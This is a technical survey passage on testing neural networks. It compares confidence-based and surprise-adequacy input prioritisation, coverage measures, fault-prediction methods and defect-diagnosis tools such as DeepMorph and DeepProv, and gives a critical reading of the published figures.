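$$\mathrm{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c(x)^2.$$

Probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13 give a score of about 0.23, and an even split between two classes gives 0.5. A simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability. With two classes, both scores always rank inputs in the same order.

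Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini revealed errors earlier than surprise coverage did, but they measured APFD only on MNIST and included adversarial images. Weiss and Tonella argued that including these images gave DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks make the smallest change that alters the prediction, which often leaves the wrong class only slightly ahead of the right one, and DeepGini readily detects such inputs.

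Weiss and Tonella's replication, which also compared the multimodal scores, therefore used realistic corruptions, such as blur and noise in images and typing errors in text. It covered 39 ways of ordering inputs and 32,200 trained models, including those retrained on selected inputs. The table gives average APFDs over 100 networks per dataset. LSA and MDSA are the per-class versions, and each corrupted set also includes the ordinary test inputs.

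| Test set | LSA | MDSA | DSA | DeepGini | 1 minus highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 87.5 | 89.9 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 65.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61.0 | 64.3 | 76.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 64.3 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
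| Film reviews | 55.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Film reviews, corrupted | 56.1 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

The surprise columns show orderings by raw score, from most to least surprising, not by surprise coverage. DSA was the best surprise score on every set, but confidence did better on all of them. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 69% accurate, the APFDs correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80 for DeepGini, 0.66 for DSA and 0.50 for LSA, which means that ordering the photographs by LSA was no better than ordering them at random.

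Confidence was also much faster to compute. Ordering an MNIST test set took one second with DeepGini, one minute with MDSA and almost 18 minutes with DSA. DeepGini had no significant advantage over the simpler confidence score, so a tester can use the highest probability alone.

DSA performed closer to confidence in an earlier study. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a related collection of handwriting. They ordered the test images by raw DSA and by entropy, another measure of how evenly the output probabilities are spread. Their version of APFD divides the area under the detection curve by the area for a perfect ordering, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

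| Network | Accuracy on EMNIST | Entropy | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95.7% | 94.8 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| B | 89.7% | 91.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| C | 86.1% | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| D | 72.9% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 |

DSA computed from the last layer performed about as well as entropy on all four networks. The networks were all less accurate on EMNIST than on MNIST. Byun and colleagues take this as a sign that the two datasets differ, so more of the errors may involve unfamiliar handwriting. However, digits are the easiest case for surprise scores, and they trained each network only once. Their result shows that DSA can match confidence, but not that it adds anything.

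### What happens when surprise is sorted into bands

The gap looks much larger in a recent comparison. Li and colleagues tested DuFP, their combination of ambiguity and atypicality, against 23 other methods on six datasets. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the six surprise methods had APFDs between 49.7 and 53.0, while DeepGini had 77.2 and DuFP 78.8. Taken at face value, these figures mean that surprise barely predicts failure.

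Li and colleagues divided the range of surprise into bands, as surprise coverage does, instead of ordering the inputs by surprise directly. They then used a greedy procedure that picks inputs from bands that no earlier input has reached. Each input belongs to exactly one band, so once the procedure has picked one from every occupied band, no remaining input can add coverage and they are all tied. Unless the program breaks these ties by surprise, which neither Li and colleagues nor Weiss and Tonella mention, the scores no longer affect the order.

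Weiss and Tonella used 1,000 bands, and Li and colleagues say they followed the same approach. Surprise can therefore determine at most the first 1,000 positions in the ordering of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of which Li and colleagues' network misclassified about 1,970. If all of the first 1,000 images were failures and the rest came in random order, the APFD would be about 70, still well below DeepGini's 77.2. If 30% of the first 1,000 were failures, compared with 20% overall, the APFD would be about 53, which is the best result the surprise methods achieved.

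The procedure also picks inputs from the least surprising bands, where failures should be rarest. This makes sense for building a varied test set, but not for finding errors quickly.

Weiss and Tonella tried both versions in their replication study. On ordinary MNIST, the banded versions of DSA and LSA had an APFD of roughly 65, while the raw scores reached 92.5 and 87.5. (Elsewhere they call the banded versions "just mildly inferior", which doesn't fit these figures.) Banding therefore accounts for much of the poor performance of surprise, at least on digits, but not all of it, since the raw scores also did worse than confidence on all eight test sets.

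Li and colleagues don't report results for ordering inputs by the raw LSA, MDSA or DSA scores. The closest they come is a test of the weight $\lambda$, where a value of 1 orders inputs by atypicality alone. This usually did worse than an intermediate weight, but they show the size of the difference only in a plot. The result supports the view that atypicality alone is a poor guide to failure, but it doesn't go as far as the figures near 50, which suggest that it is useless.

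Another method in the comparison, DATIS, uses traces without sorting them into bands. It finds the training examples whose traces are nearest to the test input's and compares their support for the predicted class with their support for the best-supported other class. The table gives APFDs on the ordinary test sets, and the DATIS results use only its ranking stage.

| Test set | Best banded surprise method | DATIS ranking | DeepGini | DuFP |
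| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.7 | 81.8 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| AGNews (news stories) | 61.4 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| DBPedia | 54.5 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 95.6 |

Activation traces contain a lot of information about errors. DATIS was slightly behind DeepGini on most sets and well ahead on DBPedia, while DuFP beat DeepGini on all six sets, by 0.5 to 4.9 points. The important factor seems to be whether a method compares the predicted class with competing classes. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to compute, whereas DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second. The improvement may still justify the extra computing time when a doctor has to provide each label.

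### Fine-tuned networks

Teams that adapt a pretrained network usually fine-tune it, training it a little further on a small set of examples from their own setting. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) compares the original network with the fine-tuned one. If the two classify an input differently, the input probably lies in a region where fine-tuning moved the boundary between classes, and errors should be more common there.

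MetaSel is a small network that estimates the chance that a fine-tuned network will get an input wrong. It uses the class scores of the fine-tuned network and the original, the differences between those scores, whether the two predicted labels agree, and a measure of how unusual the input is for each network. It learns from labelled examples on which the fine-tuned network's answer is known to be right or wrong.

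Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested it on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, each adapted to a particular kind and severity of image corruption. They divided the number of failures found by the most that could be found within the labelling budget. For example, if a network fails on 500 inputs and a tester finds 80 failures with 100 labels, the score is 0.80. They used this measure instead of APFD because a team with a small labelling budget cares only about the top of the list.

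Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared MetaSel with ten other methods, including the surprise scores LSA, DSA and MDSA. For corruptions of medium severity, they name the best of the ten for each of 23 networks at four selection budgets between 1% and 10% of the test set. None of the surprise scores came first in any of these 92 comparisons. A method that combines the network's uncertainty with disagreement among separately trained copies came first most often, in 43 comparisons, and DATIS came first in 27. On average, MetaSel closed about 30% of the gap between the best of the ten and a perfect selection.

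MetaSel uses more information than a surprise score does, including known failures that it learns from. That difference doesn't explain how surprise compared with confidence, since DeepGini and two other simple confidence scores were each the best of the ten at least once. All the test images had artificial corruptions of the same type that the networks had been fine-tuned on, so they were probably more familiar than the inputs that surprise scores suit best.

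### The failures that surprise finds and misses

Confidence and surprise respond to different changes in a trace. In a typical classifier, the class scores are weighted sums of the activations in the last hidden layer. If a trace moves in a direction that doesn't affect these sums, the output probabilities stay the same, but the trace gets farther from the training data and its surprise rises. If the trace moves a short way across the boundary between two classes, the prediction changes, but the surprise may hardly change.

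Ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the training data, so few are likely to be far from every training trace. Many errors probably occur on inputs that resemble another class, such as a shirt that looks like a coat. Low confidence identifies these inputs directly. A density score can miss them, because two neighbouring classes may overlap in a region where both have plenty of training examples. It also selects unusual images for labelling even when the network gets them right.

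Surprise should do better on errors far from the training data, where a network can be confident without good reason. Results on Li and colleagues' adversarial test sets, each half ordinary inputs and half attacked ones, give some support for this. DeepGini's APFD was 51.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 50.3 on SVHN, hardly better than chance, while DuFP's was 66.8 and 65.8. Some of the attacks can keep altering an image after the prediction has changed, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. This may be why DeepGini did poorly here after scoring above 98 in Feng and colleagues' adversarial tests. It is unclear how much of DuFP's advantage came from atypicality, since both of its parts use traces. On SVHN, a simple count of active units scored higher than DuFP, at 69.4.

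Both confidence and surprise miss an error if the network is confident and the trace looks typical of the wrong class. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for such errors by comparing the final network's output probabilities with those of up to 30 copies saved at different points in training. They measure the difference for each copy as half the sum of the absolute differences, so a change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) counts as 0.3. They average this over the copies and combine it with the gap between the final network's two highest probabilities.

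An input whose prediction kept changing during training is suspect, even if the final network is confident about it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, predictions changed more for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. The method requires saved copies of the network from during training, which a team that downloads a finished model may not have. It would also be poor at detecting errors that the network learned early and kept, for example from consistently mislabelled training images.

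Networks that output a number instead of a class have no softmax confidence to rank inputs by. Byun and colleagues tested two such networks, which estimate the position and heading of a taxiing aircraft relative to the centre line of a runway. They ran each network 100 times with random units switched off and ranked the images by how much the output varied. This ranking scored 86.2 for one network and 77.6 for the other on their version of APFD, and it gave high priority to images of intersections where no centre line was visible. LSA and MDSA also work without classes, but Byun and colleagues did not test them, so their study does not show whether surprise would find these failures sooner.

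## Judging and improving a whole test set

A team can order its test inputs sensibly and still have a poor test set. A classifier may get 99% of 10,000 photographs right only because the photographs are easy. Testers of conventional software use code coverage to guard against weak test sets, and several research groups have built similar measures for neural networks from the activations that the training set produces.

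### Coverage based on training ranges

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records the lowest and highest activation of every unit on the training set. Most test inputs should keep a unit inside this range, and only unusual ones should push it outside. Defects could appear in either region, so *DeepGauge* measures the two separately.

*K-multisection coverage* divides the range of a unit's training activations into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of those sections that the test set reaches. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 and $k = 5$, so each section is 2 wide. If four test inputs give the unit activations of 1, 1.5, 7 and 12, the 1 and the 1.5 fall in the first section and the 7 in the fourth, so the coverage is 2/5, or 40%. The 12 doesn't count because it is outside the training range.

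*Boundary coverage* is the share of the two outer regions, here below 0 and above 10, that the test set reaches. The value 12 falls in the upper region and no value falls in the lower one, so boundary coverage is 50%. *Strong activation coverage* counts only the upper region, so it is 100%. For a whole network, each measure is the number of sections or regions reached across all units, divided by the total number.

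Test inputs often can't push a unit below its training range. A ReLU unit can't output less than 0, so if its training range starts there, its boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. In Kim and colleagues' 2018 results for one of their steering networks, strong activation coverage is almost exactly double boundary coverage at every step, as one would expect if no unit ever fell below its training range.

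Kim and colleagues' objection to counting active units applies here too. An input can reach only one section per unit, so with 1,000 sections nearly every input scores 0.1% on its own, as *DeepGini* (2019) also points out. Boundary coverage counts an activation of 10.1 the same as one of 1,000.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes later measures that use more of the information in a trace. TensorFuzz groups traces into clusters, starting a new one when the distance between traces exceeds a threshold, and counts the clusters. Other measures track which units are active along paths through several layers.

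### Surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues' alternative, surprise coverage, starts from one surprise score per input. The tester chooses a lower bound $L$, an upper bound $U$ and a number of bands $n$, and divides the range between the bounds into $n$ bands of equal width. Surprise coverage is the share of bands that contain at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in b_i \text{ for some } x \in X \,\}\right|}{n}, \qquad b_i = \left(L + \tfrac{(i-1)(U-L)}{n},\; L + \tfrac{i\,(U-L)}{n}\right].$$

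The six traces in the earlier two-unit example have DSA scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.71, 0.80 and 2.50. With $L = 0$, $U = 2$ and four bands, each band is 0.5 wide. The first three scores fall in the first band, the next two in the second, and 2.50 is above the upper bound. The six inputs therefore cover two of the four bands, or 50%.

Coverage depends heavily on $U$. If the tester raises it to 3, the bands are 0.75 wide, the score of 2.50 falls in the last band, and coverage rises to 75%. At $U = 20$, all six scores are in the first band and coverage drops to 25%. Surprise has no maximum, so the tester can't calculate the right bound and has to judge how strange an input can be before it is irrelevant to the task.

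Kim and colleagues set their bounds by hand, and the bounds changed between their two articles. For one layer of the steering network Chauffeur, the LSA bounds were 0 to 5 in 2018 and −70 to 0 in the 2023 evaluation, so the two ranges meet only at 0. A coverage figure means little without its bounds. It also depends on the number of bands. Six inputs could fill every band if there were four, but at most 0.6% of the 1,000 bands that Kim and colleagues used.

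Each input has one score, so it can fill only one band. With 1,000 bands, full surprise coverage therefore takes at least 1,000 inputs. In code coverage, by contrast, a single test may run hundreds of instructions, so testers can look for the smallest set of tests that runs every instruction.

Inputs in the same band may also have nothing in common except their score. A badly written 3 and a badly written 8 can be equally surprising for different reasons. A tester who discards the 8 as redundant keeps the same coverage but might lose the only test that reveals a particular defect.

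### Coverage rises when the inputs get stranger

In 2018, Kim and colleagues measured coverage on the 10,000 ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then added 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks. The table shows the percentage coverage before and after they added all 5,000 images.

| Measure | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
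| Surprise coverage (LSA) | 29.5 | 62.0 | 46.2 | 63.2 |
| Surprise coverage (DSA) | 46.0 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| K-multisection coverage | 68.4 | 77.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 6.5 | 43.5 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Strong activation coverage | 10.9 | 57.3 | 12.6 | 47.7 |

Every measure rose, though neuron coverage rose only slightly. The 2023 evaluation extended the experiment to more networks and added surprise coverage based on MDSA. Coverage rose by more than 0.1 percentage points in 147 of 169 steps, and neuron coverage was again the main exception.

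Kim and colleagues also wanted surprise coverage to agree with the older measures, since disagreement might mean it measured something other than diversity. The agreement is weak support for surprise coverage, because the usefulness of the older measures is disputed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states one objection in its title.

The rise in coverage is not evidence that high-coverage test sets reveal more failures, either. Adding inputs cannot lower any of the measures in the table, and Kim and colleagues did not add 5,000 more ordinary images for comparison. An input can also be surprising for a harmless reason. Some of the high-surprise road images in the 2023 article are hardly distorted but have a brownish tinge that is rare in the training data.

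The steering results from 2018 illustrate the problem. Adding 700 road images with a black rectangle raised surprise coverage from 30% to 42%. Then adding 700 images with altered lighting raised it to 76%, nearly three times as large an increase. Yet the network's mean squared steering error was slightly higher on the images with a rectangle (0.42) than on those with altered lighting (0.38).

### Failures compared with harmless noise

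A fairer test adds two sets of equally altered inputs, one that causes failures and one that doesn't. Ren, Song and colleagues did this with transformer language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). They tested neuron coverage, the three measures based on training ranges, and two newer kinds of measure. They left out surprise coverage because it doesn't count parts of the network, so their results apply to it only by analogy. Their largest model has 7 billion weights, which is small for 2026.

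The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. An attack then misspelled or replaced words in each text until the model's answer changed. For comparison, they made 5,000 "noise" texts with similar alterations that left the answer correct. In one task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" in one pair didn't change the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

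Adding either the erroneous texts or the noise greatly increased some measures. On BERT-type models, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 percentage points with the erroneous texts and by 19.3 with the noise. On T5-type models, the noise raised it more, by 20.8 points compared with 19.9 for the erroneous texts.

Ren and colleagues report that errors added an average of 0.32% to coverage across all measures and models. (They give 0.28% in their detailed results, and the rounded figures in their table average about 0.23 percentage points.) Many of the differences are statistically significant, so errors do raise coverage slightly, but far too little to help a tester. Almost all of the increase in coverage came from the texts being new.

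Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two other sets, one the same size and one larger, each made by slightly altering a small number of the originals. A good measure should rank the varied originals first, then the larger set of near-copies, then the smaller one. Coverage ranked them in this order in 26 of 33 classification settings. For BERT, boundary coverage was 50% for the originals, 42% for the larger set and 32% for the smaller one.

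Another experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance of classes. For BERT, boundary coverage was 39.9% for 2,500 texts from one class. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it only to 42.0%, while adding 2,500 from a second class instead raised it to 49.6%. Coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 settings.

Most of the exceptions had one of two causes. When the threshold for counting a unit as active was low, ordinary texts already activated nearly every unit, which left little room for an increase. The other cause was that one of the newer measures depends on how much the activations in a layer vary, so adding texts close to the average can lower it. A variant avoids this by ignoring such texts, but its result depends on the order in which the texts arrive.

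A team can use coverage to notice that its test set is repetitive or lacks a class. But if the test set is labeled, the team can check class balance by counting the examples in each class.

### Predicting how many faults a test set will find

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a team can estimate what share of a network's faults an unlabelled test set would reveal, and so decide whether the set is worth labelling.

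To avoid counting every wrong answer as a separate fault, the researchers took the training images that the network misclassified, used another network to extract their visual features, and grouped similar images into clusters. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it includes at least one image from the cluster. If there are ten clusters and the test set contains errors from four of them, its fault detection rate is 0.4, however many errors it contains. The clusters are estimates of defects, because similar-looking failures can have different causes and the researchers didn't repair the networks to check.

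The method draws many random subsets of different sizes from the training set and calculates the coverage and fault detection rate of each. It fits a curve that predicts the rate from the coverage, then uses the curve to predict the rate for a new test set. To calculate a training image's surprise, the program has to leave that image out of the reference set. Otherwise the image would be its own nearest neighbour, and its DSA would be zero.

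Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of network and image collection, from MNIST to ImageNet. Within each one, ranking the training subsets by surprise coverage gave almost the same order as ranking them by fault detection rate, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. These correlations don't by themselves show that surprise is related to failure, because a larger subset both fills more bands and includes more kinds of error, so the two measures would rise together anyway. A coverage measure based only on the images did just as well.

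The shape of the curve matters more in practice, and it differed from one network to another. With DSA, subsets that detected nearly all the faults filled less than 40% of the bands on two networks and less than 70% on two others. Coverage got close to 100% only on ImageNet. No single coverage target, such as 80%, suits every network, and a team that insisted on full coverage would often keep adding tests long after it had found every known fault.

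The fitted curves were moderately accurate on new test subsets. Predictions of the fault detection rate based on DSA surprise coverage had a typical error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.06 to 0.26 for individual networks. Predictions based on LSA were so inaccurate that the team ruled LSA out. On two networks, the real rate was about eight times the predicted one.

Mutation testing worked best, with a typical error of 0.09. It makes many slightly damaged copies of the network, for instance by shuffling some weights or disabling a few units, and scores a test set by how thoroughly its inputs expose them. An input exposes a copy if the original network classifies it correctly and the copy doesn't. The whole procedure took about five times as long as it did with DSA. A team could reasonably use surprise coverage for a quick estimate and mutation testing when more depends on the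 answer.

All of these predictions assume that the test set resembles the training set, so a team can't use them to judge how well its tests would reveal failures on unfamiliar inputs, where surprise was supposed to be most useful.

### Using coverage to generate tests

A tester can also use coverage to search for new inputs. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and repeatedly altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. Whenever an altered text increased coverage without causing an error, the program kept it to alter further. Each run produced 10,000 texts.

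| Guidance | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The combination raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. The article's abstract gives the correct gain, but its introduction incorrectly gives 3.35%. The gain is larger than the noise experiment would suggest. Ren and colleagues argue that a weak signal can accumulate over many rounds because the program keeps building on the texts that produced new internal activity.

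Guidance also takes time. The combined version needed about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on tasks where the models generate text. Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of texts rather than equal computing time, so it is unclear whether random changes would have done as well if the program had used the same time to produce more texts.

### Retraining on surprising images

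In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise can help in choosing images for further training. For each attack, they picked 100 adversarial images at random from one of four ranges of surprise: the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the scale from 0 to $U$, or the whole scale. They trained the network on these images for five more epochs (passes through the training data), then measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images from that attack. They did the same for a steering network with three kinds of altered road image, and repeated every experiment 20 times.

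The widest range did best in 13 of the 23 settings. If the range made no difference, each range would do best in about six. However, in eight of the 13, the widest range led by less than a quarter of a percentage point. In one of these, the average accuracy was 92.56% with the widest range and 92.55% with the lower half, while single runs typically varied by 0.7 points or more. The widest range was never the best for the steering network.

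The article's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 77.5%". This figure comes from retraining the digit classifier on FGSM images selected by DSA. Accuracy was 11.65% before retraining, 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter of the DSA scale, and 27.69% after retraining on images from the whole scale. The 77.5% is the relative increase from 15.60% to 27.69%. (The article's text gives the final accuracy as 28.69%, which would make the improvement 84%, so the 27.69% in its table must be right.) The retrained network still misclassified almost three quarters of the attacked digits. When LSA was used instead, retraining on images from the whole scale gave the lowest accuracy of any range against the same attack, at 23.70%.

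Training the network on any adversarial images often mattered much more than how surprising those images were. Against BIM-A, the digit classifier's accuracy rose from 9.38% to between 93% and 96% for every range of surprise and both surprise scores. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy only on altered images, so the network may have become worse at reading ordinary digits.

Picking from the whole scale is almost the same as picking adversarial images at random, since it excludes only those with a surprise above $U$. The experiment gives some reason not to limit retraining to the least surprising images, but it doesn't compare choosing by surprise with choosing at random. The later Hyundai study made that comparison, and surprising images helped about as much as random ones.

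## Locating and repairing the defect

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 300 photographs, most of which have high surprise scores. The developer can tell from the scores that the network processed these photographs unusually, but not whether to collect more data, correct some labels or redesign the network. The scores also don't show which layer or units to examine, because each score reduces a whole trace to one number.

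Finding a cause takes a more detailed comparison. Some early tools used differences in internal activity to guide a particular kind of repair. *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares a faulty network's internal states to select inputs for further training. On simple tasks such as digit recognition, this raised average accuracy from 75% to 93%, compared with 85% for the best existing method. *NNrepair* (2021) finds patterns of active units that usually accompany a correct answer, uses them to identify suspicious units, and solves a set of constraints to correct those units. Neither tool shows whether the fault lies in the data or in the network's design.

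### Following a failing input through the layers

*Detecting Deep Neural Network Defects with Data Flow Analysis* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepMorph, a tool that attributes a network's poor accuracy to one of three causes. A *structure defect* is an unsuitable design, such as too few layers. *Insufficient training data* differ from the inputs the network receives in use, for example when a self-driving car is trained mostly on data from sunny days. *Unreliable training data* contain wrong labels.

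DeepMorph attaches a small extra layer, ending in a softmax, to every hidden layer of the network. It freezes the network's own weights and trains only the extra layers, using the original training set. Each one learns to guess the class from the activations of a single hidden layer. If $S_j$ is the list of class probabilities at layer $j$, the *footprint* of an input is

$$[S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n],$$

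where $S_n$ is the network's own output. The comparison with the training data is indirect. The extra layers have learned what the training traces of each class look like at each depth, so their probabilities show which class a failing input resembles there. Gu and colleagues considered using Mahalanobis distance instead, but it needed too much computation and the traces might not be Gaussian.

For each failing input, DeepMorph then ranks the *correct* class at every layer, where 1 means that the class has the highest probability at that layer. Someone therefore has to supply the right answer for each failure. The table gives made-up examples for a five-layer digit classifier.

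| Rank of the correct digit, layers 1 to 5 | Trend | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | Improves but never reaches 1 | Structure defect |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Gets worse | Unreliable training data |
| 4, 6, 3, 5, 4 | Goes up and down | Insufficient training data |

If the rank keeps improving from layer to layer, the layers are extracting useful features, and a stronger network might classify the input correctly. If it keeps getting worse, the network was probably trained on similar images with another label. If it fluctuates, the training set probably has few similar images. These are reasonable guesses, but the same trends could have other causes. For example, a 4 whose upper strokes almost meet could look more like a 9 at each successive layer even if all the training labels are correct.

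The program counts how often the rank improves and how often it worsens from one layer to the next, and compares each count with a threshold of one fifth of the number of layers. (The article's pseudocode swaps two of the diagnoses, which contradicts the explanation in its text.) The diagnosis for each failing input counts as one vote, and the diagnosis with the most votes is the result for the whole network.

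### Planted defects and real networks

Gu and colleagues tested DeepMorph by planting defects in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They removed 40% to 80% of the training images from half of the classes, relabelled 30% to 70% of the 4s as 9s or of the cats as dogs, or removed layers from the network. The planted defect got the most votes in all 40 faulty networks.

| Planted defect | Share of votes for the right diagnosis |
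| --- | --- |
| Missing training images | 67% to 82% |
| Wrong labels | 43% to 79% |
| Missing layers | 48% to 63% |

A perfect score is impressive when guessing would get about a third right, but some margins were small. In one network with missing layers, 48% of the votes were for the correct defect and 43% were for insufficient training data. Diagnosing a single failure is therefore much less reliable than the overall result.

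The planted defects were also large, and each network had exactly one. DeepMorph cannot report that a network has no defect, because its rule assigns every failure to one of the three causes. This is a serious gap, since Gu and colleagues wanted to help developers tell fixable defects from unavoidable errors.

Gu and colleagues also ran DeepMorph on four networks without planted defects. It diagnosed a structural defect in one, and adding normalisation layers raised that network's accuracy from 91.7% to 92.8%. It diagnosed insufficient data in the other three, and their accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points after retraining with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. But augmentation helps most image classifiers, and they had trained the original networks without it. They didn't try the remedies that DeepMorph had not recommended, so the gains are weak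 evidence that its diagnoses were right.

A developer who correctly diagnoses unreliable labels still has to find the wrong ones. Gu and colleagues suggest inspecting training examples that resemble the failures. Another option is to use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output.

### Faulty features or a faulty decision

A classifier can fail because its earlier layers extract the wrong features, or because its last layer assigns the wrong class despite good features. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They split an image classifier with ten classes, including trucks, ships and frogs, into an encoder (everything before the last layer) and a head (the last layer).

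Hu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the encoder's 512 output activations to the 512 numbers that CLIP uses to represent an image, so that CLIP could classify an image from the classifier's trace. If CLIP classifies the image correctly by itself but incorrectly from the mapped trace, the encoder has probably lost something important, so they call this an encoder error. If CLIP is also correct from the mapped trace, the information was there and the head misused it. For example, the classifier classified one ship as a dog, but CLIP still recognised a ship from the mapped trace.

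The classifier misread 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of those correctly, and the method attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check these attributions, Hu and colleagues planted defects by randomising a few units' weights. The method attributed 91% of the resulting failures to the encoder when the damage was spread throughout the encoder, and 98% to the head when the head was damaged.

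The method did badly when Hu and colleagues damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, attributing 3,064 failures to the head and only 1,183 to the encoder. They note that the encoder's count fell to 438 when they redrew the boundary so that the block belonged to the head, so the method does respond to the location of the damage. But a developer who relied on the original result would have repaired the head instead of the encoder.

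A program can also compare the mapped traces with concepts expressed in words. CLIP can represent a concept such as "wheels" in the same space as an image, so the program can check whether a trace is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Hu and colleagues made this comparison for every pair of 18 concepts, which gives a grid of 324 cells that they call a *semantic heatmap*. For a group of images, each cell contains the share whose traces are closer to the first concept in the pair than to the second. Subtracting the heatmap for failures from the one for correct answers shows which concepts the two groups differ on.

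For trucks with encoder errors, the largest differences among the relevant concepts mostly involved wheels and text. A developer could respond by collecting more pictures of trucks with visible wheels or lettering, whereas a list of unit numbers would be much harder to act on. However, there were only eight such trucks, so the differences of 0.25 to 0.45 amount to about two to four images. Hu and colleagues also didn't retrain the network to test whether adding such pictures would help.

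They also used heatmaps to flag failures as they happen, by checking whether a new image's heatmap is more like those of past failures or those of past correct answers. This caught only 16.3% of ordinary misclassifications and passed 95.1% of correct answers. They attribute the low rate to having few failures to build the heatmaps from. The rates for the ten classes are all at least 50%, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 16.3%, and the test included only about 40 failures, too few for the class rates to mean much.

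### Graphs of active units

DeepMorph analyzes each layer separately, while an *inference provenance graph* also includes the connections between layers. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) took the idea from computer security, where investigators trace an intrusion by linking logged events, such as a program starting or opening a file.

In a simple layered network, each node of the graph is a unit that was active on one particular input, and it stores that unit's activation. In an image network, a node is usually a channel, a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in the image. An edge joins two active nodes if the first feeds into the second, and its value is the weight of that connection. Edges for operations without learned weights, such as pooling, have a value of 1.

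The two systems that use these graphs decide differently which units are active. DeepProv goes by the activation function, so a ReLU unit counts as active if its output is above zero. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, set a threshold $\tau$ and keep node $v$ only if

$$\lVert h_v \rVert \ge \tau,$$

where $h_v$ is the list of numbers that describes its activity. Suppose a layer has three units with activations of 0, 0.2 and 3. DeepProv keeps the second and third, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the third.

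The edge weights are fixed after training, so only the activations and the choice of active units vary between inputs. The graph therefore contains no information about an input that isn't already in a trace over all the layers. But it arranges this information by how the units are connected, which could make patterns that span several layers easier to learn.

Both systems compare groups of graphs by training a graph neural network, a second network that takes graphs as its input. This network combines each node's activation data with data from its neighbours, and repeats this step several times. NeuroTrace uses three rounds, so each node ends up with information from units up to three connections away. The graph neural network then averages the results over all nodes and outputs the probability that the input was adversarial.

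DeepProv then works backwards from this prediction to score how much each node and edge contributed to it. Nodes with high scores for attacked inputs become candidates for repair.

In 2024, Fei Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector called CIGA, which uses *critical inference graphs*. These graphs leave out more of the network, keeping only the units most important to the output. CIGA finds those units with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides the credit for it among the units in each earlier layer. Ben Hmida and colleagues object that some of the discarded units might reveal an attack even though they matter little to the prediction.

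### Changing activations instead of weights

DeepProv can in principle compare any two groups, such as people of different sexes or images inside and outside the training set. Its main experiments compare normal and adversarial inputs, and the repair is meant to make the network treat adversarial inputs more like normal ones. DeepProv changes activations while the network is running and leaves the weights the same.

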